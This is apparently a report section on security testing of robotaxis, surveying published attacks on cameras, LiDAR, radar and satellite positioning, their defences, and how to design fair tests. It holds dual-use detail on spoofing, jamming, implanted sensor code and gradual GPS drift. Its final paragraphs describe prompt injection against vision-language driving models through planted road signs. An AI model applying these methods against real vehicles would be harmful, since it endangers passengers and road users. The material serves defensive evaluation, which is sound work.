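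The University of Florida announced in September 2026, in *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, that several stereo sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models share this weakness. In one test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and part of it appeared close enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. They used simulations and a real vehicle at a closed test site, but the announcement does not give the size of the errors. Ordinary fences can cause the same problem, so a phantom obstacle beside a striped wall may be a fault rather than an attack.

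Results differ on how much pattern an attacker needs. The Florida team found that a small, well-placed pattern could be enough. *DepthVanish* (2025) tested a small patch with a simple repeating pattern 7 m away, and the software still measured the distance as 7.1 m. A pattern with regular gaps worked much better, so a camera that withstands one stripe pattern may still be fooled by another. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covered a whole vehicle with a texture that blends it into the background, which caused a complete driving system to miss obstacles and plan faulty paths.

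Scratches on a camera lens can also shift its depth estimates. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) found a shift as large as −10.7% in daylight, which would make the van at 30 m seem about 27 m away. The experimenters also measured how much the estimate varied from frame to frame without an attack, since a shift of a few per cent can't be attributed to scratches without that baseline.

### Designing the test

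The table describes a closed-track test of the reference ride's cameras. Each choice in the test design can inflate the attack success rate if the tester makes it carelessly or after seeing the results.

| Choice | What can inflate the result | A sounder choice for the reference ride |
|---|---|---|
| Sign and object | Using only the sign that the attack suits best | Stop sign, speed limit sign and parked van, in the sizes found on the route |
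| Distance | Photographs from a few chosen positions | A continuous approach from beyond the distance at which the car reads a clean sign, with 23 m marked |
| Speed | Standing still; for false signs, also driving slowly | 50 km/h, plus slower runs for comparison |
| Light | Indoor tests, or only the hour that favours the attack | Sun, dusk and headlights, with a light meter reading for each run |
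| Repeated runs | Counting every video frame as a separate trial | Counting each complete approach once |
| Clean control | No control, or only an unaltered sign | An unaltered sign, plus one with plain stickers of the same size in the same places |
| Success | Choosing the measure afterwards | "The car has not registered the sign by 23 m", written down beforehand |

Counting the 43 images from one approach as separate trials is a mistake, because they share the same sign, sunlight and printer and are closer to one trial than to 43. If an attack fails in three out of three approaches, its true success rate could still be as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level. If it fails in 30 out of 30, the upper limit drops to about 10%.

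Adding runs makes a test longer, and outdoors the light changes as it goes on. Wang and colleagues needed over two hours per car for three runs of each sign, and estimated that 30 runs of each would take at least ten hours. Alternating clean and altered signs throughout the day can reduce the problem, because the changing light then affects both.

A test can also build the control into each run. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) let small research cars drive normally for five seconds, then projected false lane lines for the remaining eight. The cars steered far off their normal course. This was a closed-loop test on real hardware, but the cars moved at 1 to 2 m/s, used a single camera and drove in controlled light, so their steering errors don't show how far a taxi would steer off course.

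Depth tests also require knowing the true distance. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) reports tests in which a ground robot with car-like cameras approached two patches from 10 m to 2 m away, collecting about 144 image pairs per test. The robot had no LiDAR, so the reference distances came from stereo calculations on altered versions of the same scene rather than from an independent laser measurement. Even the 10 m starting point is within the taxi's stopping distance, so a similar test for the reference ride would have to start much further away.

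### What camera defences gain and what they miss

The most common defence is adversarial training, which adds altered images to the training data so that the model learns to read them correctly. Researchers who design attacks often offer their patterns for this purpose, as in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026). The method requires examples of the attack in advance, and it can make the model worse at reading ordinary signs.

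Other defences clean up the image before the model reads it, or change how the model learns. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026) compared nine of them on two public sets of sign images. Every one made at least one case worse. On one model, JPEG compression raised accuracy on patched signs by 8.7 percentage points but lowered it on shadowed signs by 11.8. Randomised smoothing, which averages the model's readings of several noisy copies of the image, cut one model's accuracy on ordinary signs by 72 points.

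MohajerAnsari and colleagues propose a tenth method, which uses language to train the classifier. Before training, a vision-language model describes each sign, for instance as white with a red border and the number 50. During training, an extra penalty pulls the classifier's internal representation of an image towards the description of the correct sign. The car then runs only the ordinary classifier, so the defence adds no computing time on the road. It improved results for every combination of attack, model and image set, and barely affected performance on ordinary signs. Replacing the descriptions with irrelevant text lowered accuracy on shadowed signs by 6.4 points, which suggests that the descriptions account for some of the improvement.

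The gains still leave many errors. In the best case for shadows, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 73.9%, so the model misread about a quarter of the signs. In the best case for natural light, it rose from 42.3% to 55.5%.

The researchers also put a printed patch on a real 35 mph sign. Ordinary models read it correctly 6 times out of 16, and the new ones 12 times out of 16. Each set of 16 readings came from four models reading the same four photographs. Even if the 16 readings were independent, 6 correct would fit a true rate of about 15% to 65%, and 12 correct a rate of about 48% to 93%. The readings are not independent, because one unusually clear or blurred photograph can affect four of them. The furthest photograph was taken from 4.6 m, which the taxi covers in a third of a second at 50 km/h. The experiment shows that the defence can help with a real patch, but not how much it would help on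 an approach at that speed.

For stereo cameras, the Florida team changed the conventional software to recognise repeated patterns and avoid choosing a wrong match, and modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns. These changes address the cause of the error, so they should help with fences as well as attacks. They would not help against a sticker on a stop sign, which fools the classifier without causing a depth error. Sign memory also gives only partial protection, because it helps when a sign is hidden but preserves false signs.

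A defence also needs testing against attackers who know about it. MohajerAnsari and colleagues computed their attacks against other, fixed models and left attackers with access to the defended model to future work. Such an attacker could rerun the optimisation with the defended model in place of f. A tester who has the car maker's cooperation can do this first, and the model's accuracy against the new attack is a better guide to how well the defence works than its accuracy against old patches.

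## Testing LiDAR and radar against false and missing echoes

A LiDAR measures how long light takes to return, so the stickers and stripes that mislead a camera barely affect it. To fool a LiDAR, an attacker has to change the echoes.

### How a mistimed echo moves a point

The sensor calculates distance from a pulse's flight time, halved because the light travels out and back:

distance = speed of light × time ÷ 2

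Light travels 0.3 m in a nanosecond, so each nanosecond of error in the round trip moves a point by 15 cm. The echo from the delivery van 30 m ahead takes 200 ns. If a stronger pulse from another source reaches the receiver 100 ns before the echo, the sensor may accept it and place the point only 15 m away, well inside the 23 m that the taxi needs to stop.

One stray LiDAR point rarely matters, because perception software detects clusters of points the size and shape of a car or a person. With enough points in the right places, an attacker can create an object that is not there. An attacker can also make a real van disappear from the point cloud, even when nothing blocks the view of it, by scattering its points to random distances or moving them so close that the sensor discards them.

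### From a few false points to hidden pedestrians

False objects were hard to create at first. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) recorded false echoes indoors and fed them into Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. Replaying the echoes never produced an obstacle, because a real car reflects many more points over a much wider angle. The team had to compute a pattern that exploited a weakness in the detector. An attacker would therefore have needed to know how the detector worked and to place each point precisely.

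In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) tested spoofing attacks on nine LiDAR models, with the laser and the sensor stationary and at most 10 m apart. They injected more than 6,000 false points into the Velodyne VLP-16, the older sensor used in most earlier studies. Imitating a nearby car takes only about 2,000 points, so an attacker could create a fake car directly, without exploiting weaknesses in the object detector. But of the seven sensors in their injection tests, they could form a chosen shape only on the VLP-16.

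Most of the newer sensors vary the timing of their pulses, a feature manufacturers added to stop LiDARs from interfering with one another. An attacker cannot predict when the next pulse will come, so the false points appear at scattered distances. On the sensor that varied its timing least, the scatter had a standard deviation of 1.5 m.

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues then added the measured scatter to recorded road scenes on a computer. They counted an attack as successful if the detector reported any object overlapping the planned position. Without the scatter, five detectors reported the false car in 80% to 100% of cases. With it, their average rates fell to between 16% and 34%. Training data mattered just as much. One detector design had an average rate of 10% after training on Baidu's data and 100% after training on another set.

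The vulnerable versions could recognise a car from as few as ten points, so false cars were easy to plant but real cars were harder to hide. Detectors that resisted false objects tended to be worse at detecting real ones. Testing only for false objects, or only for missing ones, can therefore make a detector look safer than it is.

Removing objects proved easier than adding them, because the attacker does not need to know when the sensor fires. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues flooded the receiver with rapid pulses, which is closer to jamming than to spoofing. Apollo failed to detect five real cars in front of the sensor for more than 10 seconds.

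They tested the consequences in a simulator, where a car running Apollo approached a stationary saloon at 40 km/h, with ten runs per condition. With three of the four sensor models, the car hit the saloon every time if the attack began 18 m or more away, but only once in 30 runs if it began at 10 m. The stopping formula from the reference ride gives about 16 m at 40 km/h, so a car that had already seen the saloon would be braking before an attack at 10 m began. A test at 50 km/h should therefore start the interference well before the taxi is 23 m from the obstacle.

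The fourth sensor sent its pulses in pairs and used the gap between them as a fingerprint, rejecting most echoes that lacked it. The simulated car never hit the saloon in 70 attack runs with this sensor. Fingerprinting was much less effective against false objects, because about 100 random points still got through and some detectors needed only ten to report an object.

### Tests at driving speed

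*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues in 2025, describes the first test of a laser attack on a LiDAR moving faster than 5 km/h. On a private test road, a person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof at up to 60 km/h towards a pedestrian standing 2 m outside the lane. The attack equipment stood at the roadside and tracked the car from up to 110 m away.

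On a sensor with varied timing, the attack hid the pedestrian in at least 96% of frames between 70 m and 20 m away. Higher speed did not weaken the attack. At 50 km/h, the detector missed the pedestrian in every frame over that range, which includes the full distance the reference taxi would need to notice someone and stop.

The team also overcame fingerprinting, by concentrating the pulses on the moments when the sensor scanned the target. The results for that sensor need a closer look, because its detector often missed the pedestrian without any attack:

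| Distance to the pedestrian | Missed without an attack | Missed during the attack, at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 51% | 50% |

The attack made no visible difference between 20 and 30 m, but it made a large difference further away. A car at 60 km/h needs about 31 m to stop, by the formula used for the reference ride. The earlier 70 simulated runs without a collision are therefore evidence that fingerprinting works against one attack, but they don't prove that it works against others.

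Frame percentages also don't show how the misses are spread over time. Between 70 m and 23 m, a taxi at 50 km/h receives about 34 frames from a LiDAR that scans ten times a second. The software may start tracking a pedestrian after two detections in a row but not after two isolated ones. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* lists conditions for removed points to end in a collision, including high continuity, a close target and sensor fusion dominated by LiDAR. Testers should therefore record the longest gap in detection as well as the average detection rate.

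Sato, Suzuki and colleagues also tested a small vehicle driven by Autoware, an open-source driving system, using an older LiDAR with predictable timing. Without the attack, it stopped 7 m short of an inflatable car. During the attack, it drove into the inflatable car at no more than 5 km/h. In a separate test at 15 km/h, it stopped in front of a false wall and stayed there until the attack ended. These closed-loop tests used a real vehicle but did not reach road speed, and the 60 km/h runs did not use automated driving.

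*PhantomLiDAR* (2024) used electromagnetic interference instead of laser light to disturb the sensor's output. Other attacks target the car's position estimate, which *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) did with false LiDAR points.

### What pulse defences cost

Varying the timing barely reduces range, speed or eye safety, so Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues recommend it for every future LiDAR. It does little against flooding, because rapid pulses arrive whatever the timing.

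A stronger fingerprint needs more pulses per measurement, but eye-safety rules limit the total laser power. Splitting that power over N pulses reduces the sensor's range to roughly 1/√N of its single-pulse value. A LiDAR that detects an object at 200 m with one pulse would detect it at about 141 m with two and 100 m with four. Wavelengths that are safer for the eye would allow more power, but changing the wavelength means redesigning the sensor.

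Flooding turns part of the point cloud into random scatter, which software can detect without knowing what was there before. Recovering the hidden pedestrian is harder. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) explains that the scattered points hold almost no information about the original scene, so its method uses the full waveform, the record of returning light over time, before the sensor reduces it to single distances. That helps only if the sensor keeps the waveform, so a car maker would have to ask for it when buying the hardware.

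### Mirrors and films

A mirror can produce both effects with no laser at all. If it deflects a pulse away from the car, no echo returns and the object behind the mirror disappears. If the pulse bounces off the mirror, hits something else and returns the same way, the sensor assumes a straight path:

apparent distance = distance to the mirror + distance from the mirror to the other object

If a mirror 10 m ahead reflects the sensor's light onto a wall 5 m from the mirror, the software places a wall 15 m straight ahead, where the road may be empty. Varying the timing of the pulses or giving them a fingerprint doesn't help, because the light did come from the car's own sensor.

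In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) tested whether a mirror could hide a traffic cone in a car park in clear, dry weather. The cone, 4 m ahead of the car, disappeared from the point cloud in every configuration. But the car was stationary, and the mirror stood between it and the cone, so a car that drove on would have hit the mirror first.

The false objects had more effect on driving. Autoware reported an unknown object when the mirror was small, then a car with 65% and later 74% confidence as the mirror area grew. The test car, driving itself at 8 km/h, stopped every time a false car appeared, sometimes abruptly in the middle of a turn. The rear-end collision that Yahia and colleagues describe happened only in a simulator, where the vehicle behind followed a basic car-following rule. How often it would happen in traffic depends on how closely and attentively people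 follow a robotaxi.

The researchers also tried a thermal camera. It showed the mirror as a cool rectangle on warm tarmac, and no heat at the false car's position. Hot weather can erase the contrast, and a van parked all day might also match the road's temperature, so a lack of heat is a weak reason to ignore an obstacle. Yahia and colleagues propose a defence inside the LiDAR that would look for echoes with the unusual strength or shape of a mirror reflection, but they have not built it.

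Someone can put tape or film on the sensor's window in a moment while the car is parked. Opaque tape blocks the beams behind it and leaves a gap in the scan. Clear film that bends the beams is less obvious, because it changes the measured directions but leaves the distances almost correct. By geometry alone, a bend of one degree would shift a point 30 m away sideways by about 0.5 m, which could make a van at the kerb appear to be in the taxi's path. A sensor can check for unusual reflections from its own window, but a very clear film may reflect too little to trigger the check.

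### Malicious code inside the sensor

A LiDAR runs software, and whoever controls that software controls the point cloud. In *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2026) put dormant code into an Ouster LiDAR, with help from the manufacturer's engineers in a closed test environment. They showed what an attacker could do after compromising a supplier, an update or a repair, but did not reveal a flaw in the products that Ouster sells.

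A short light signal from a handheld device activated the code. The signal worked from 91 m away with the sensor stationary, and on a car passing at about 56 km/h. It didn't need careful aim, and indoors, reflections off walls and ceilings were enough. Sunlight sometimes activated the code by accident, so a tester might find it before an attacker uses it.

Once active, the code could add person-shaped objects, delete real ones or stop the sensor altogether. Hallyburton and Pajic demonstrated each effect once on a real autonomous vehicle running its normal driving software:

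- When the LiDAR stopped sending data, the vehicle made an emergency stop. This was an explicit failure, although it looked like an ordinary fault.
- When false people appeared ahead, it swerved repeatedly and then abandoned its route.
- When the code deleted a traffic barrel, the vehicle drove into it. This was a silent failure, since the data kept arriving on time and in the right format.

The vehicle also had working cameras, but they did not prevent the collision. One run per effect shows that the outcome is possible, but not how often it would happen.

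Secure start-up and signed software make it harder to load unauthorised code. These protections fail if someone inserts the code before the manufacturer signs it, and a signature may not cover calibration files. Hallyburton and Pajic therefore also recommend that the sensor prove to the car, while running, that its software is approved. That check must be fast enough not to delay the point cloud, and it is not yet a standard feature of sensors.

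### False echoes in radar

Radar calculates distance from the difference in frequency between its outgoing tone and the echo. If the tone rises by 20 MHz every microsecond, the difference for the van 30 m ahead is 4 MHz. A false signal with a 2 MHz difference would put an object at 15 m. Khan and colleagues report that researchers have created phantom obstacles by spoofing radar. Radar's picture is coarse, so the software can't rely much on an object's shape to reject a false one.

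A better check is to compare an object's measured speed with the change in its distance. The reference taxi approaches a stationary van at 13.9 m/s, so the van's distance must fall by 0.7 m every 50 ms. A radar can reject an object when the two measurements disagree, unless an attacker fakes both consistently. Varying the chirps unpredictably makes that harder, as varying the timing does for LiDAR, but strong radio noise can still drown out the real echoes.

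### Comparing the methods

| Method | Access needed | Distance | How long it lasts | What people might see | Defence in the sensor, and its limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser adds points | View of the car from the roadside | At 60 km/h, a false wall up to 60 m ahead | While the laser is on target | Nothing, the light is infrared | Varied timing; some detectors still accept scattered points |
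| Laser removes points | View of the car from the roadside | Laser up to 110 m away | While the laser is on target | Nothing, the light is infrared | Fingerprinted pulses; a later attack overcame them |
| Mirror | The roadside, beforehand | Tested within about 20 m | Until someone moves it | The mirror | Recognising mirror-like echoes; still only a proposal |
| Film on the window | A moment beside the car | On the car itself | Until someone removes it | Perhaps a faint mark | Checking the window for reflections; clear film may pass |
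| Implanted code | Supplier, update or workshop | Activated from up to 91 m | Until someone replaces the software | Nothing | Signed and verified software; fails if the code was there before signing |
| False radar signal | Radio range of the car | Depends on the transmitter | While the transmitter is on | Nothing | Checking speed against distance; fails if both are faked |

These studies hid obstacles from a car driving itself at 40 km/h or more only in simulation. The rear-end collision involving a mirror was also simulated, as were the effects of varied timing on detectors, which were calculated by applying sensor measurements to recorded scenes. The tests in which a pedestrian went undetected at 60 km/h, a car stopped for a mirror, and a car hit a barrel used real hardware, away from public traffic.

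How long an attack stays in place also affects its risk rating, because a mirror on a corner can affect every taxi that turns there, while a laser has to follow one taxi at a time.

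## Testing whether the car can be misled about where it is

The false position in the risk table scored 3 because it could send the taxi into oncoming traffic. If the taxi's other sensors corrected the position, the score would fall to 2. The right score depends on how easily someone can fake a satellite signal and how much weight the taxi's software gives that signal.

### Why civilian satellite signals are easy to imitate

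Satellite positioning systems include the American GPS and the European Galileo. Each satellite broadcasts its own position and the exact time. A receiver works out how long the signal took to arrive and converts that into a distance:

distance = speed of light × travel time

A signal from a GPS satellite, about 20,000 km up, takes roughly 70 ms to reach the car, and the receiver uses that travel time to calculate its distance from the satellite. Three such distances would fix the car's position if the receiver had a perfect clock. Because it doesn't, it needs a fourth satellite to work out its clock error. A timing error of 10 nanoseconds in one signal changes the calculated distance to that satellite by 3 m.

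GPS signals are faint, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out. Their format is public, and most civilian signals carry no proof of origin. As Jung and Yoon (2025) note in *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection*, the link is also one-way, so a receiver cannot query the satellite. If a false signal is stronger than the real one, the receiver may lock on to it and calculate a position the attacker chose.

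A crude false signal often makes the car's calculated position jump, which software can detect. A more careful attacker matches the real signals first, then takes over gradually. *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications* (2026) reports that a standard catalogue of attack patterns rates gradual attacks as highly unlikely, because of the knowledge and equipment they require, but potentially very damaging. Liu and Papadimitratos (2025), in *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information*, call spoofing in general relatively easy. Both assessments can be right, but the low feasibility rating in the risk table fits only gradual attacks.

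Digital signatures could make satellite signals harder to imitate. Galileo already signs its messages and GPS has a protocol for it, but most self-driving cars on the road have receivers that cannot check the signatures, according to Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues (2026), in *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation*. Signatures also don't stop someone from rebroadcasting a genuine signal.

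### How the car blends its position readings

Apollo, Baidu's driving software, takes 200 inertial readings a second, five LiDAR positions and one satellite position. To produce a LiDAR position, the software matches the latest point cloud against a stored map. Each new position then corrects the inertial estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + gain × (reading − old estimate)

This is the core of a Kalman filter, the most common way to combine position readings. The gain is a number between 0 and 1 that the filter calculates from the uncertainty of each input, expressed as a variance:

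gain = variance of estimate ÷ (variance of estimate + variance of reading)

Before using a reading, the filter checks whether it is plausible. A common rule rejects any reading that differs from the estimate by more than 1.96 times their combined standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 0.6 m, the limit is about 1.2 m.

In a teaching model much simpler than a real car's software, the gain is fixed at 0.1 and every satellite reading is 1 m too far to the right. The first update moves the estimate 0.1 m. The remaining difference is 0.9 m, so the second update adds 0.09 m, and so on. After n updates the estimate is off by 1 − 0.9ⁿ metres, which is 0.65 m after 10 updates. The error passes 0.8 m, the side margin of the reference ride, at the 16th update. At one satellite reading a second, that takes 16 seconds, or about 220 m of road.

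The plausibility check never triggers, because even the largest difference, the first, is 1 m, which is under the limit. The taxi also drifts in the opposite direction from the error, because its software steers left to bring the estimate back to the centre of the lane.

Adding a second sensor with correct readings shrinks the drift. The table gives the error in metres just after each false reading.

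| Teaching model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 16th | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False satellite readings only | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| One correct LiDAR reading after each, gain 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Five correct LiDAR readings after each, gain 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Five correct LiDAR readings, but LiDAR gain 0.02 and satellite gain 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

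With five correct readings for every false one, as in Apollo, the taxi stays well inside its lane. In the last row, the LiDAR position is uncertain, for example because of heavy rain or an out-of-date map. The filter then gives more weight to the satellite readings, and the taxi crosses the line.

### FusionRipper

Many engineers expected this kind of blending to defeat satellite spoofing in practice. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) tested that belief in *Drift with Devil*, using Apollo's position software, which normally locates a car to within about 5 cm.

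They first calculated the largest position error that ten seconds of false satellite readings could cause. On an artificial drive without sensor noise, the error never exceeded 0.076 m. On a recorded drive in California, the error stayed below 0.895 m, the amount needed to leave a local road, in 76% of the ten-second windows, so blending does help. But in 14% of the windows the error grew exponentially and passed 2 m. These were mostly moments when ordinary noise had already made the LiDAR position and the overall estimate uncertain. As the estimate moved away from the car's true position, the correct LiDAR positions began to fail the plausibility check, and the software discarded the readings that could have corrected the estimate.

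An assessor who tested Apollo only on clean simulated data would have measured an error of under 8 cm and passed it. Tests of positioning software therefore need real sensor noise, including periods when the signal is poor.

The team then built FusionRipper, an attack that exploits those uncertain moments, and tested it on six recorded drives, four on local roads and two on motorways. They entered the false readings in software and transmitted nothing. An attack succeeded if, within two minutes, the sideways error became large enough to take the car off the road or, in a separate count, into the opposite lane (2.4 m on local roads). On every drive, the attack succeeded from at least 97% of possible starting moments for leaving the road and at least 91.3% for entering the opposite lane. Success took less than 30 seconds on average.

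These rates are for the best attack settings for each drive, which the researchers chose with hindsight. Settings chosen using other drives with the same car succeeded in 84.2% and 80.7% of cases, which is a fairer guide to what an attacker could achieve. Random false positions almost always failed on Apollo.

In a simulator, a car running the full Apollo software hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in another. Its obstacle detection was switched on, but only Apollo's localisation software determines whether the car is still on the road. Shen, Won and colleagues did not attack a real car, for cost and legal reasons. They assumed that an attacker following the taxi could measure its position to within centimetres. When they tripled the expected errors, the success rates on the California drive were still 84.3% and 74.2%.

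The results apply to Apollo as it was in 2020. Other companies keep their position software secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has the same weakness. In the risk table, an assessor should not lower the impact of a false position because the car has other sensors, unless the maker shows that those sensors correct the error even when the LiDAR position is poor.

### Misleading the map matching

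An attacker could also target the car's LiDAR-based position estimate. Software makes this estimate by shifting and rotating the point cloud until it fits the map or earlier scans. Buildings on all sides make the estimate reliable. In an open place with one wall, most of the useful points lie in one direction, and a roadside laser might alter nearly all of them.

*SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) scores how vulnerable each place on a route is to attack. In simulation, the average position error was about 1 m when attacks came from random positions and 11 to 14 m when the attack positions were chosen using the score. A robotaxi operator could use the score to find stretches where the car needs additional position sensors.

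The researchers also tried the attack outdoors on a small ground vehicle with three matching programs. Removing points shifted the estimated path by 4.2 to 8.4 m and adding false ones shifted it by 2.8 to 4.8 m, all far more than the 0.8 m margin. But the programs had no inertial or satellite data, and the researchers had limited the LiDAR's range to 50 m, so the vehicle was easier to mislead than a typical robotaxi.

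D-SLAMSpoof, the 2026 attack by Nagata and colleagues, also works where there are plenty of buildings. They simulated it at 100 places on each of three routes, against three programs, two of which use inertial data. It produced an error of at least 3 m in 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for an older method. It also succeeded nearly every time in a physical test indoors, with an older LiDAR on a robot-like rig. However, they counted 100 computer runs on each recording, so the result is better evidence about the software than about how often a real attack would work. They expect the attack to be weaker against newer LiDARs that vary their pulse timing.

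The same team proposes a defence called ISD-SLAM, which compares the movement calculated from the LiDAR with the movement measured by inertial sensors and wheels, which a laser cannot alter. If the two differ too much in direction or speed, the software discards the LiDAR position and uses the inertial estimate until the attack ends, then restarts the LiDAR matching. In simulation, 96% of its alarms were correct and it detected 97% of the attacked moments.

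The inertial estimate can cover only a short gap before its accumulated errors use up the side margin. Nagata and colleagues also found it hard to choose alarm settings for a route they did not know in advance.

### A wrong place in the lane or a wrong street

A sideways position error of 1 m can cause a crash within seconds but doesn't change which street the taxi takes. An error of 200 m could put it on the wrong street, where it might drive normally to a place the passengers didn't request.

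The larger error should be easier to catch in a car with a working LiDAR map, because the buildings around the taxi would not match those on the false street. The danger is greater if the route planner or the dispatch system uses the satellite position without checking it against the map. Lane errors and route errors need separate tests. For the lane, the tester should record the largest sideways error and the time taken to reach 0.8 m. For the route, the tester should record whether the taxi leaves its planned roads and where it lets the passengers out.

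GPS spoofing can also mislead a car at a junction about whether it is moving. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (Mohammadi, Ahmari and colleagues, 2025) describes an "overshoot" attack, which makes a moving car appear stationary, and a "stop" attack, which makes a stationary car appear to move. Either could cause a braking or turning error without a steady drift in the car's reported position.

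### Interference on real roads

Satellite interference already affects drivers on a large scale. Since 2022, navigation across Russia, especially in Moscow and the south, has regularly connected to satellites but shown completely the wrong location, according to CNews' *Китайцы создали навигационную систему, которой не страшны глушилки* (2026). IVBG.ru's *Эксперт рассказал, что делать при сбоях в работе систем навигации* reports that spoofing in St Petersburg disrupts drivers' navigation as well as taxi and delivery apps, but neither article mentions driverless cars.

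One robotaxi service has operated through such interference. During the Iran war in early 2026, satellite navigation showed wrong locations in the United Arab Emirates and several neighbouring countries. Autogo began commercial rides in Abu Dhabi on 13 March. The National's *How Abu Dhabi's autonomous taxis navigate GPS glitches to ensure safe travels* (2026) quotes a director of Autogo's parent company as saying that the cars compare satellite positions with camera and LiDAR data and discard false ones. On the reporter's ride, the safety officer never touched the wheel. This is encouraging, but the company published no measurements, and one smooth ride doesn't show how the car would cope with a false signal aimed at it.

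In the United States, thieves have stolen more than $100 million of data centre equipment from lorries since June 2026. In one of the largest thefts, they falsified the tracking coordinates so that nobody could follow the cargo, according to RNTF's *Highway thieves are spoofing GPS to steal millions in data center-bound cargo* (2026). The false coordinates misled the people monitoring the lorry but did not steer it. A robotaxi operator's staff could be misled in a similar way if they rely on the car's reported position to find passengers who need help.

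A mass stoppage can look like an attack even when it has another cause. More than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis halted in Wuhan around the end of March 2026, some in fast traffic with passengers inside. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026), police attributed the stoppage to a "system malfunction" after a preliminary investigation and did not mention satellite interference. None of these reports describes a false signal pushing a driverless car out of its lane.

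### Detecting a false position

Some checks examine the radio signal. A sudden rise in power may reveal a false transmitter, and a receiver with several antennas can tell whether all the supposed satellite signals come from the same direction. Reflections off buildings also change a signal's power and direction, so these checks can raise false alarms in cities.

Other checks compare the satellite position with something the attacker doesn't control. Painted lane lines are a good reference for errors within the lane. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, compared the car's blended position with its place between the lines in the camera image. On recorded drives, the check detected every FusionRipper attack before the car touched a line and raised no false alarms. Predicting the car's movement from control commands, a method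 borrowed from small drones and rovers, did little better than guessing.

The team also tested the lane check on a car-sized chassis that drove itself. The chassis stopped in the middle of its lane with the check, but without it the chassis left the lane and the researchers had to stop it by hand. The check cannot work where there are no lane lines, as in many junctions, but only 15 of 1,813 recorded attacks reached their goal in such places. The check also depends on the camera. It withstood a published attack on lane detection, but the researchers did not test an attack that misleads the camera and the satellite receiver at the same time.

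To catch larger errors, the software can compare satellite movement with the car's own speed and turning. If the limit on disagreement between them is fixed, small errors can add up without exceeding it, as Mohammadi and colleagues showed on recorded drives. They set the limit at 1.79 m, the largest disagreement in clean data, and simulated 101 false steps of 1.41 m each. Every step was under the limit, but together they moved the position by about 140 m. A limit that adjusts to recent clean readings classified the data correctly 98.4% of the time. But each false step was larger than the taxi's side margin, so the result is evidence that an adjusting limit helps keep the car off the wrong street, not that it keeps the car in its lane.

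A check can also add up the differences over time. Ordinary errors fall on both sides of zero and largely cancel out, but in the teaching model the first ten differences all point the same way and total 6.5 m. In *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026) train a model to follow how the disagreement grows. On one data set, the model detected both attacks within four readings of their start, but two attacks are too few to estimate a detection rate.

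Wi-Fi and mobile networks offer another reference. Their positions are too coarse to keep a taxi in its lane, but they don't drift, so Liu and Papadimitratos combine them with motion sensors, which are precise over short periods. They tested the method on Android phones during real interference and on simulated driving data. At a low false alarm rate, it detected up to three times as many attacks as the methods they compared it with.

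Aldeen and colleagues compare manoeuvres instead of distances. A vision-language model uses camera images, speed and turning rate to judge what the car is doing. If it judges that the car is turning right but the satellite track shows a left turn, the software raises an alarm. The researchers drove on public roads in Alabama and added the false positions to the recordings afterwards. The model identified every wrong-turn and stop attack and 88% to 93% of overshoot attacks. The method does not cover drift within the lane, since a car that drifts half a metre is still going straight.

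Jung and Yoon showed in experiments that a false position can, in principle, stay within the range that an inertial check accepts. Tests should therefore include an attacker who knows which checks the car uses, and measure whether the checks raise an alarm and how far the position moves before they do.

Detectors need as much testing in normal driving as they do under attack. A detector that checks the position once a second and wrongly flags 1% of correct readings raises 36 false alarms an hour. If the taxi stopped for each one, false alarms would strand passengers far more often than attacks would.

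## Testing driving models that read text or steer directly from images

Aldeen and colleagues used a vision-language model to detect when the satellite track contradicted the camera. In other driving systems, such a model recommends the manoeuvre or plans the path, so an attacker can target the model's decision instead of one sensor's reading.

A conventional sign reader recognizes only signs on a fixed list, so a home-made board reading "Proceed" has no effect on it. A vision-language model can read any words in view. This helps at roadworks, where a board may carry an instruction that no engineer foresaw, but the image doesn't show who wrote the words. Security researchers call it prompt injection when someone plants text that a model follows as if its operator had written it.

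An end-to-end driving model can have a similar weakness even if it doesn't read text. It may not produce a list of objects for other software to check, so an altered image can directly change the car's path.

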